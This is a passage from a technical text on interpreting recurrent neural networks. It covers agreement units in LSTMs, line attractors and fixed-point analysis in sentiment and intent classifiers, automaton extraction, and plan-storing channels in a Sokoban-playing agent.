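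In the original Italian model, the most important unit was unit 815. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects followed by singular nouns, but only from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects followed by plural nouns. Unlike the two English units, unit 815 encodes both singular and plural, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. Removing the unit sets it to zero, which is neutral between the two, yet the network still does well with singular subjects. This suggests that singular is the network's default.

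Removing units in groups showed the default to singular verbs more clearly. For plural subjects with singular attractors, average accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed the top two units, and to around 10 per cent when they removed more. At that point the networks chose the singular verb nearly every time, whereas a network that had only lost the subject's number would guess and get about half right.

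In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units, and seven of the 19 used one unit for both singular and plural. So the storage method appears reliably, but the number of units and the values assigned to them vary between training runs. The researchers speculate that LSTM gates favour local codes for simple features because each gate acts on a single unit's content, and they propose testing this in networks with different gating.

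Grammatical gender gave similar results. In sentences such as the Italian for "the boy near the mother is short", where the adjective has to match "boy", accuracy was close to chance after the researchers removed three units. Accuracy did not fall below chance for either gender, so they found no default gender.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

With this circuit, the network should get the inner verb wrong in "The sons that the girl near the fathers loves avoid the dog", where it reads two subjects before either verb. The long-range units store the number of "sons" and close their input gates. Only the short-range units can then store the number of "girl", and they switch to plural at "fathers". When the network has to predict "loves", both kinds of unit signal plural, and no unit reliably signals singular. The outer verb, "avoid", should be easier, even though it is further from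 its subject.

The researchers compared four types of sentence, with 4,096 examples of each:

| Type | Example in translation | Prediction for the inner verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Good |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | None |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor |

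In the successive types, the outer verb comes before the second subject, so the number unit can clear the first subject's number before storing the second's. In the recordings, unit 815 returned to around zero after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. In the nested types, the unit held the first subject's number until the last verb.

The network made almost no errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences whose subjects differed in number, it did better than chance on the outer verb, and on the inner verb in the short type. It did worse than chance on the inner verb in the long type, usually choosing the form that matched the outer subject. The circuit predicts errors in this direction, and a general difficulty with long sentences would not explain them.

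#### How people did

The researchers then tested 61 Italian psychology students. The students read sentences one word at a time, at two words per second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each student read 540 sentences, of which 180 had a verb with the wrong number, 180 were acceptable and 180 were fillers, many with other kinds of mistake. The researchers counted a missed agreement mistake as an error.

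If people also rely on a small store for the subject's number, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects conflict. They did, in both short nested sentences (p = 0.02) and long ones (p = 0.008). Conflicting subjects should also cause more errors on the inner verb when a phrase separates it from its subject. Errors did rise slightly, but the difference wasn't significant. On the hardest sentences, where the network fell below chance, people stayed just above it (p = 0.028).

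The researchers conclude that the network has no recursive procedure, meaning one it could apply again at each level of nesting. They leave open whether people have one. People may also lack one, and may keep track of two open subjects where the network keeps track of one, but fail at three. Sentences with three levels of nesting are nearly impossible to follow and rarely occur.

The comparison has some limits. The network had to predict a verb it had not yet read, while the students judged a verb in front of them. The students also had instructions, 40 practice sentences per session and feedback after every answer. This difference in preparation became important in later work on transformers. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reported that those models failed too. But according to the review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*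 (2026), Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the human participants had received instructions. When he gave a large transformer two or eight example sentences first, it outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. The same objection applies less clearly to the LSTM, because the recordings show why it fails, but nobody seems to have tested whether examples would help it.

#### One unit for several numbers

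The argument from the circuit depends on a unit storing only one subject's number at a time. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) report an exception. They trained LSTMs on artificial sentences made of noun-like, verb-like and adjective-like symbols, with much deeper nesting than in natural language. They could vary depth and length separately, because extra adjectives make a sentence longer without adding nesting.

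In the network trained on the deepest and longest sentences, unit 23 encoded whether each of several nouns was singular or plural. A single value can do this for more than one noun if, for example, one noun adds ±1 and another adds ±0.5, which gives four distinct values. Just before each verb, unit 23's value separated sentences that needed a singular verb from those that needed a plural one. In sentences with three nested subjects, removing the unit reduced accuracy to near or below chance on singular forms of the second and third verbs, counting from the innermost. At depth five, the critical units for the fourth verb were 4, 23 and 26 for singular forms and 5, 6 and 7 for plural forms.

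So the Italian models' limit of one subject comes from what those networks learned, not from their number of units. But even with practice on deep nesting, the artificial-language networks did not learn a general rule. They handled sentences longer than those in training, but did not reliably handle more deeply nested ones. Beyond the training depth, they could still do well on the innermost verbs, and sometimes on the outermost one, while failing on those in the middle. This resembles the division between short-range units, which track the latest noun, and long-range units, which retain the first.

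### Gender in French

A French noun's gender usually can't be inferred from its meaning, so a network has to learn it for each noun. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), the adjective has to be feminine to match "robe", although the masculine "sac" is closer. An earlier study, *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022), had found that an LSTM handled such agreement well, even with up to 11 words between the noun and the adjective, and had suggested removing units to find the ones that carry gender.

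Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina carried out that search in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (2025). They used eight networks, each with two layers of 650 units, trained on French Wikipedia. Three of the networks used the same weights for input and output words. They tested adjectives and past participles, with singular and plural nouns, zero to 11 intervening words, and attractors that differed from the subject in gender, number or both.

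They found between one and five critical units per network, although their summary table lists at most three for any of them. Removing one of these units lowered accuracy by more than 40 per cent in some constructions where a noun of the other gender came between the words that had to agree. Some networks had a single gender unit, while others had separate gender units for singular and plural nouns.

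Sukumaran and colleagues describe one network in detail. Unit 1098 carried gender for both singular and plural nouns, and unit 870 mattered mainly for plural nouns. Both became active at the noun and kept their cell values up to the adjective or participle. Unit 958 mattered mostly in longer sentences and those with attractors, and its values did not separate neatly by gender. They call it a syntax unit, by analogy with unit 1150. They do not report the recurrent weights from unit 958 to the gender units' gates, so the evidence that it controls them is weaker than in the English network.

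Removing gender units disrupted agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues relate this to the default reasoning that Jumelet and colleagues described for number. On this view, the network predicts masculine when it has no other evidence, and the gender units mainly signal feminine. But Sukumaran and colleagues also suggest that the network may encode masculine more redundantly or diffusely, and zeroing single units can't distinguish the two explanations. Removing the gender units together might, because if masculine is the default, accuracy on feminine nouns should fall well below 50 per cent, as it did for plural subjects in Italian.

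Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025), in *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, looked for directions instead of units. They trained the same two-layer design on Hindi. A Hindi-Urdu verb agrees with its subject, or with its object if the subject has a case marker and the object doesn't. The network chose the right gender 81 per cent of the time. The researchers used linear classifiers to find directions in the hidden state that separate marked from unmarked nouns. They then reflected the state across these directions, which turns "marked" into "unmarked" and leaves other directions unchanged. Their results indicate that the network uses these directions and keeps case information available as the sentence continues. The method doesn't require the feature to correspond to any single unit, but it doesn't show whether a few units carry most of it.

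### Agreement in transformers

Lakretz and colleagues had hoped to find out how their circuit emerges during training. Yao and colleagues answered a similar question for transformers, using copies of a billion-parameter model and ten smaller ones saved during training. Early on, all the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. They had learned agreement after about 2 per cent of training. At that point many neurons contributed, and the number needed for half of the effect generally shrank later while accuracy stayed about the same. The decline was uneven. In the largest model, the estimate fell from 42 neurons to 21, then rose to 41 before falling again. Conclusions about how local a network's code is might therefore depend on when in training the network is examined.

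In the fully trained large model, Yao and colleagues narrowed the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head, the component that moves information between word positions. Ten neurons act at the subject and eight at the word before the verb. Some of the eight work against the correct verb, so removing them alone should improve agreement. The same components accounted for most of the effect in sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73 per cent and a sufficiency of 82 per cent. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and say that other routes carry grammatical number too.

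The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a much smaller transformer. Removing its internal signals for "plural" from a plural subject made it produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. The corresponding signals for "singular" had less effect. Results were similar in two larger models.

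These transformers and the Italian LSTMs thus seem to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. The English LSTM only partly fits this pattern. Its biases favour singular verbs, but it also has a unit, 988, that records singular subjects. Without that unit, it does only slightly better than chance on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets". The default may be enough unless a plural noun comes just before the verb, in which case the network needs an explicit record that the subject was singular.

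## Following a decision through the whole state vector

Lakretz and colleagues could trace agreement to a few units because those units carried most of the information the network used for it. A network that classifies a whole review may instead combine small contributions from every unit in the layer. In that case, the analyst can treat the state as a single point, as in the earlier PCA plots, and work out which movements of that point change the answer.

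### Reading the output at every step

A network that gives a text one label normally applies its output layer only to the last hidden state. An analyst can apply the same layer to every earlier state as well:

```
score_t = w · h_t + b
```

If classes A and B have separate output weights, the quantity to plot is A's logit minus B's, (w_A − w_B) · h_t + b_A − b_B, which determines the odds between them.

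Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, plotted this score while a sentiment classifier read "This movie is awesome. I like it." They also tested a version with "extremely" and "definitely" and another with "not" and "don't", padded so that the matching words lined up. The network handled both the emphasis and the negation correctly. Most of their results are for a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which has gates like the LSTM but no separate cell state. They repeated the main analyses on an LSTM and got similar results.

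We can also project each state onto a direction estimated from recordings, such as the difference between the average final states of positive and negative reviews. This direction may differ from the one the output layer responds to. Suppose two units average (1, 2) after positive reviews and (−1, −2) after negative ones, and the output weights are (1, 0). The estimated direction is (2, 4), which weights the second unit twice as heavily as the first, although the output layer ignores the second unit.

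In an LSTM that reads forwards, the state after ten words is the same as the final state for a text of only those ten words. An early reading is therefore the answer the network would give if the text stopped there, not a forecast of the final answer. It may not be a sensible probability either, because the network was trained only on its answers to complete texts, and half a sentence may be unlike any of those texts. In a bidirectional LSTM, an early reading isn't even the answer for the shortened text, because the backward half has already processed the rest.

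A score near zero is ambiguous too. The state may contain no evidence yet, or a cell may store evidence that its closed output gate keeps out of the score. In the second case, the score jumps when the gate opens, perhaps long after the word that provided the evidence.

Early readings also give too much weight to the latest words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that a positive or negative word shifts the score strongly at first, and that part of the shift fades over about 50 tokens (roughly, words). Suppose "great" adds a lasting 1 and a temporary 0.5, and "awful", 100 words later, subtracts the same amounts. Just after "awful", the score is −0.5, although the lasting effects cancel out. To see only the lasting part, the analyst can feed in 50 padding tokens before the reading.

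The exaggeration seems to help the classifier slightly. Adding 50 padding tokens to the end of every review lowered test accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews. The network also gave extra weight to the first words of a review, because its trained starting state had much the same effect as putting the word "extremely" before them. Removing that part of the starting state lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews.

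### Finding states that barely change

The score shows how the answer develops, but not how the network keeps it between informative words. Fixed-point analysis addresses this by finding fixed points, which are states that the network's update would leave unchanged if nothing informative arrived.

The analyst first chooses a neutral input, usually a vector of zeros, and writes the network's update as a function F that takes the current state and input to the next state. For an LSTM, the state s has to include both c and h, since the next step depends on both. A numerical optimiser then adjusts s to make the following quantity as small as possible:

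```
q = (1/N) × ‖s − F(s, 0)‖²
```

Here N is the number of values in s, and q is the average squared change in one step. Each run finds only one point, so the search has to start from many states. Starting from states recorded on real text keeps the search in the region that the network uses.

Next comes linearisation, which replaces the network near a fixed point s* with the best linear approximation:

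```
Δs_t = J_rec × Δs_(t−1) + J_inp × x_t
```

Δs is the distance from the fixed point. Each entry of the matrix J_rec is a derivative that gives the effect of a small change in one value on another value a step later. The entries of J_inp give the effects of small changes in the input.

The last step is to compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of J_rec. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. A displacement in that direction is multiplied by λ at every step. If |λ| is below 1 it fades, and if |λ| is above 1 it grows. The time it takes to fade to 37 per cent is

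```
τ = 1 / |ln |λ||
```

For λ = 0.99, ln λ is −0.01005, so τ is about 100 steps. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9 steps and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

For a unit that keeps a constant fraction of its cell value and receives nothing from other units, λ is simply the forget gate. Eigenvalues become more informative when units support one another. Suppose two units each keep 0.9 of their own value and add 0.09 of the other's:

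```
c1_t = 0.9 × c1_(t−1) + 0.09 × c2_(t−1)
c2_t = 0.09 × c1_(t−1) + 0.9 × c2_(t−1)
```

The sum of the two values has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and the difference has one of 0.81, so the sum decays over about 100 steps and the difference over about 5. From the forget gates of 0.9 alone, we would expect each unit to decay over about 9 steps. If c1 starts at 1 and c2 at 0, both are at 0.18 after 100 steps. Without the cross-connections, c1 would be at 0.00003.

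Each eigenvalue has a right and a left eigenvector. The right eigenvector is the direction in which the state stays displaced, and the left eigenvector determines how much of a word's immediate effect enters that direction. The two coincide in this example but usually differ in a trained network, so the units through which evidence enters need not be the ones that hold it.

### A line of resting places for sentiment

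In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this method to LSTMs and three other recurrent designs. They trained each to classify reviews from Yelp, IMDB and SST as positive or negative. Unlike the language model with the single sentiment unit, these networks learned from sentiment labels.

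Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three PCA directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in its hidden states, whereas an untrained network required far more. When the researchers started the network from a state recorded on real text and gave it no input, the state stopped moving within a few steps. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that ran in much the same direction as the output weights.

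Such a set of states is called a line attractor. Disturbances away from the line fade quickly, while displacements along it last, so the position on the line can store a running total. The slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a displacement in the slowest direction keeps about 84 per cent of its size, and one in either of the next two keeps about 17 per cent.

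Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The slowest eigenvector pointed along the line, as expected if the network adds up these pushes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. Nearly all their combinations of network and dataset gave this result.

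The accuracy figures are compatible with counting. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word and ignores order, scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, and the LSTM scored 95.1 per cent. On IMDB, the LSTM scored slightly lower than the bag of words, with 86.9 per cent against 88.5 per cent.

The linear approximation is good for a single step, with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulate. On whole reviews, the linearised LSTM classified much less accurately than the real one. A linear network trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the loss of accuracy comes from the accumulated error and not from linearity itself. The eigenvalues describe how the network behaves near each point on the line, but not over a whole review.

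The study observed the line without intervening on it. One direct test would be to shift the state along the line halfway through a review and check whether the final score changes by the expected amount.

A line attractor can occur with either a local or a distributed code. Its direction is a vector with one entry per unit. If one entry is much larger than the rest, the line lies almost along that unit's axis. If many entries are similar in size, the total is spread over the layer. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report how the entries were distributed, but an analyst can list them without further computation.

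### How "not" changes the next word

A model that only counts words can misread "not bad" as negative. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews, their GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, nearly to that of a bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, so they must have used word order too.

The researchers first trained a GRU on an artificial language in which words had values from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The network learned a line attractor for the running total. The two modifiers moved the state off the line, to places where the same word has a different effect on it. "Good" normally adds 1, but it adds 2 after "extremely" and subtracts 1 after "not". The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", matching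 the number of words each modifier affects.

There was no list of words that act as modifiers in real reviews, so the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, the network's sensitivity to its next input. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" all had large effects, but so did less obvious words such as "two" and "poisoning".

Two directions accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in how negations and intensifiers displaced the state. Negations moved it to one part of this plane and intensifiers to another. The displacements faded with average memory times of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so "not" affects only the next few words. This analysis shows how "not" changes the effect of the word that follows, whereas attribution divides the credit for a negated phrase afterwards.

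The researchers then removed the two directions from the state at every step while the network read. This disrupted how the network handled modifiers but not how it counted positive and negative words, which is good evidence that it uses the directions. As a further check, they built a bag-of-words model in which modifiers temporarily change the weights of the words after them. The model also adjusts for the start and end of a review. It scored 95.6 per cent on Yelp, compared with 93.6 for the plain bag-of-words model and 95.8 for the GRU.

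The top two PCA directions of the recorded states did not contain the modifier directions, which have little variance because the state leaves the line only briefly. PCA also hid low-variance directions in the earlier two-unit example. The researchers instead found the modifier directions by searching for changes in the network's sensitivity.

### Triangles, planes and squares

With more than two classes, the network must keep more totals. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* that the fixed points then form shapes that depend on how the classes are related. Their main results are for GRUs, but they report the same qualitative features in LSTMs.

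When the N classes are separate topics, the states lie near a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. N − 1 dimensions are enough because the class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 6, 4 and 2, so a network with three classes needs to store only two differences.

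Aitken and colleagues tested this with artificial texts that had one evidence word per class and a neutral word. In networks with N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 dimensions held more than 95 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. With news articles from the AG News collection, the hidden states also formed a triangle for three topics and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner lay in the direction of one class's output weights, and a word such as "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner. As expected, LSTMs had two slow directions when there were three topics and three when there were four.

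Star ratings gave a different shape. The states lay close to a plane, with more than 98 per cent of their variance in two dimensions for Yelp ratings of one to five stars. A line would have been enough if the stars were just finer grades of sentiment, while unrelated classes would have needed four dimensions. One dimension of the plane roughly followed how positive the words were, and the other how intense they were. "Horrible" therefore did not have the same effect as several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars.

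When a text can have several labels at once, the totals are independent. For two emotion labels, "admiration" and "approval", the states covered two dimensions, whereas an ordinary two-class task would need only a line. In an artificial version of the task, the states formed a square.

The number of dimensions can be predicted from the training data alone, using a table of how often each word occurs in each class. This makes the analysis easier to check, since the prediction doesn't depend on the network. But the shape also depends on training choices. Stronger penalties on large weights reduced the number of dimensions, and the real emotion-label data matched the artificial version only after the classes were balanced.

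### Requests to a voice assistant

Intent detection means working out what a user wants from their request, such as to play music or get a weather forecast. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo trained small LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on SNIPS, a collection of 14,484 requests with seven equally common intents. They extended the work in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

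Each request traces a path outwards from the starting state, and paths with the same intent end close together. The researchers measured this grouping with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In the LSTMs of the later study, final states scored about 0.8, but all states together scored only about 0.5. Intermediate states are therefore less clearly grouped than final ones, which makes sense because the networks use only the final state to make a prediction. The output weights pointed in nearly the same directions as the centres of the final groups, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 means the directions are identical.

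With seven classes, an LSTM with 20 units needed five dimensions to reach 95 per cent of the variance and a GRU needed four, fewer than the six predicted by the simplex rule. The number varied with the size of the network. Using fewer dimensions doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle need only two dimensions, yet each point is the furthest out in its own direction, so seven output vectors can separate them. A simplex is the natural shape when a network has to weigh evidence for every class evenly against every other, which classifying a short request may not require.

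Another unexpected result was that the researchers found only three to five attractors for the seven intents, along with saddle points, which pull the state in along some directions and push it away along others. They report these counts only for GRUs and plain networks. The number of attractors may be small because requests are short, which lets the network give the right answer at the end without having an attractor for each intent.

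#### When some intents are rare

The later study adds ATIS, a set of real flight enquiries in which one intent, asking about flights, makes up 74 per cent of the examples. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7 per cent of the test requests correctly but did badly on rare intents. To explain this, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured how well each intent's final states were separated from the others (by silhouette score) and how closely its output vector pointed at their centre (by cosine similarity):

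| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | Separation | Alignment | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

In their interpretation, the network grouped the flight-number requests well but failed to point the output vector at the group. For aircraft requests, a well-aimed output vector made up for poor grouping. For meal requests, both steps failed.

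The distinction is useful because retraining the output layer alone might fix the first failure. But the evidence for it is thin. The flight-number result comes from eight test requests, of which the network recognised two. Requests about quantities were well separated (0.77) and well aligned (0.88), yet their F1 was only 0.55, measured on three test examples. To check whether alignment was the problem, one could replace the flight-number output vector with one that points at the centre of the group, then test on more requests.

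### Turning the states into a finite automaton

Instead of describing a continuous space, an analyst can sort the states into a few groups and describe how the network moves between them. The result is a finite automaton, a list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. For the invented quotation unit, it would have two states:

| Current state | Opening mark | Closing mark | Other character |
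| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |

The procedure assumes that when a network is trained on a rule-governed task, its hidden states form clusters that correspond to the states of the ideal automaton. The analyst records the hidden states for many sequences and clusters them, often with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that states are close to their nearest one. For each cluster and symbol, the analyst counts which cluster comes next. States in the same cluster often lead to different clusters on the same symbol, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes choosing the most frequent transition as a common solution.

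The method suits artificial languages, where the right automaton is known. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses it as a baseline on languages that need at most seven states. The default was 20 clusters, and the results were not particularly sensitive to that number. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) applies a similar method to LSTMs that had learned to distinguish valid from invalid sequences, including some from a real task with an unknown grammar.

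The important figure is fidelity, the share of sequences on which the automaton and the network give the same answer. In *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM*, Gupta, Qureshi and Longo trained LSTMs to tell from 24 readings of Italian electricity demand whether a day fell in the colder or the warmer half of the year. They converted the readings into three, five or seven symbols and extracted automata from the hidden states. The best LSTMs classified 96.4 per cent of test days correctly, but fidelity ranged from 0.48 to 0.59. With two classes, random guesses would agree with the network about half the time. These automata therefore explain almost nothing about the LSTMs' decisions, although Gupta and colleagues describe the fidelity as high.

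Small errors in the transitions add up. If the automaton moved to the right cluster 95 per cent of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would follow the network through all 24 steps on only 29 per cent of sequences.

Choosing the most frequent transition also erases gradual change. Suppose a network stores a running total as a position along a line, and the analyst divides the line into six clusters. A mildly positive word moves the state by a tenth of a cluster's width, so nine times out of ten the state stays in the same cluster. The automaton's rule for that word is therefore "stay". After ten such words, the network's state has moved a full cluster's width, but the automaton is still in the cluster where it started. A low fidelity score may mean that the network accumulates evidence in small steps, in which case a fixed-point analysis would be better.

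Clusters may be unreliable even on rule-governed tasks. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), which tests the clustering assumption on many networks, cites earlier work by Zeng and Smyth in which the clusters became unstable on longer sequences. The analyst should therefore measure fidelity on sequences longer than those used to build the automaton.

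### Slow points and neutral inputs

Fixed-point searches usually find slow points, where the state still moves a little. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted any point with q below 0.00000001, which allows each value to change by about 0.0001 per step. Over a 175-word review, steady drift at that speed adds up to less than 0.02, so the point can be treated as fixed. Over 10,000 steps the drift could reach 1, and the network would have lost whatever information the position stored. Aitken and colleagues state that their points are fixed only over about the length of a typical text. For a network that runs continuously on sensor data, the analyst should start it at the supposed fixed point, run it on neutral input for as long as it must retain information, and measure how far the state moves.

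The eigenvalues that matter most, those close to 1, are the hardest to interpret. An eigenvalue of 0.999 means slow forgetting and one of 1.001 means slow growth, so a small numerical error can reverse the conclusion. The theorem that justifies linearisation does not apply to fixed points that have an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1, and the slow direction of a line attractor has an eigenvalue close to 1.

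A vector of zeros is not always neutral. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average word embedding and got the same results, as expected, since that average was almost zero in their network. But in a river model whose weather inputs are rescaled to average zero, a vector of zeros means average rainfall every day, not a dry spell. An analyst can repeat the search with several plausible neutral inputs, such as common function words or typical dry days, and keep only conclusions that hold for all of them.

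Holding the input constant does not reveal how some networks work. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks without gates to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs. The networks received random noise as input and had to produce sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov models' outputs.

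Without input, every trained network settled at a single fixed point rather than one for each hidden state, and linearising around that point explained little. With noise, the state moved around a loop that a search with zero input would have missed. It moved slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them.

Torre and colleagues then traced the crossings to single units. In a network with 150 units that imitated a two-state model, they found two groups of three "kick neurons". Each group was silent while the state lingered in the slow region, came close to its activation threshold at the region's edge, and switched on as the crossing began. Larger groups of units accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons kept the state trapped in its region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. The same changes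 to control units did not disrupt the switching.

The same approach could work for an LSTM, although its gates may produce a different mechanism. The analyst would find where the state leaves a slow region, list the units whose gates open or close just beforehand, and hold those gates fixed to see whether the state can still leave.

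## Plans stored in the channels of a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Solving a level can take dozens of moves in the right order, whereas a classifier only needs to reach one answer. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck and the level may become unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network had no planning algorithm and no built-in model of the game's rules, yet it solved 99 per cent of the test levels. Making it stand still for a few steps at the start gave it more computation before it acted, and raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5 per cent. This behaviour suggests planning but doesn't show where a plan might be stored.

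### A channel is a map of units

The network is built from convolutional LSTMs. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced them to forecast rainfall from radar maps. A convolutional LSTM has a state vector at every square of a grid. Its equations are nearly the same as an ordinary LSTM's, but a convolution replaces each weighted sum over the whole layer. The convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every square, and the kernel covers only that square and its neighbours. On a grid with a single square, a convolutional LSTM is an ordinary LSTM.

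A channel is one dimension of these vectors, taken across the whole board. An ordinary unit has one hidden value per step, whereas a channel on a 10 × 10 board has 100, one for each square. It is in effect 100 units with shared weights, so a channel that means "push right" at one square should mean the same at every other square.

The Sokoban network has three layers of 32 channels, or 96 in total. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Its output gate uses tanh instead of σ, so the gate can be negative and flip the sign of what it lets through.

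### What probes had shown

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a network of this design. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Probes that read the surrounding 3 × 3 patch did hardly better than probes that read only the square itself, so the network stores each planned move at the square where it will happen.

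The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes replaced one path with another. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the predictions became more accurate.

To test whether the network follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When added in the third layer, these vectors made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively.

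*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on standard hard levels. A probe predicted box movements about 50 steps ahead. Editing the state changed a box's direction as intended 49.3 per cent of the time, or 82.5 per cent if any of the three other directions counted as a success. For the player's own path, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The difference from the 98.8 per cent above may come from the method, since Bush and colleagues blocked a whole route at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time.

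The 2024 study also examined why the player sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although each step loses it 0.1 points. The network had apparently learned to stall while its plan was poor. When a circle began, the probe's F1 score was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matching times without a circle, and it then rose faster than usual. Forcing the player to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

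Because the state carries over between moves, a plan can keep growing as the player acts. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to related agents with two and four layers. The four-layer agent had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps and played almost as well.

### Labelling all 96 channels

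Probes can locate a plan without showing how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, therefore examined the channels and the kernels between them in the network from the 2024 study. They inspected every channel by hand, proposed a label for each, and then tested the labels:

| Group | Channels | What a strong value at a square indicates |
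| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | The player's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. A later version of the paper is titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

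To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel from the current board and the moves the player later made. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual values, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the current board. Many channels are displaced from the board by a square or two, so fitting the regression also required finding the best shift. Overlaying such a channel directly on the board would put its moves on the wrong squares.

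The network may need to store two plans for the same square, for example if one box will cross it to the right and another will later cross it downwards. It has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. The later "down" plan is stored in a long-term channel while the short-term "right" channel keeps a gate of the short-term "down" channel closed. Once the first box has moved, the "right" signal fades, the gate opens and the "down" plan moves into the short-term "down" channel.

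Further kernels link the plan to the player's actions. One copies "push the box down" into a player-movement channel, shifted one square up because the player must stand above the box. The next-move channels then select the move at the player's current square.

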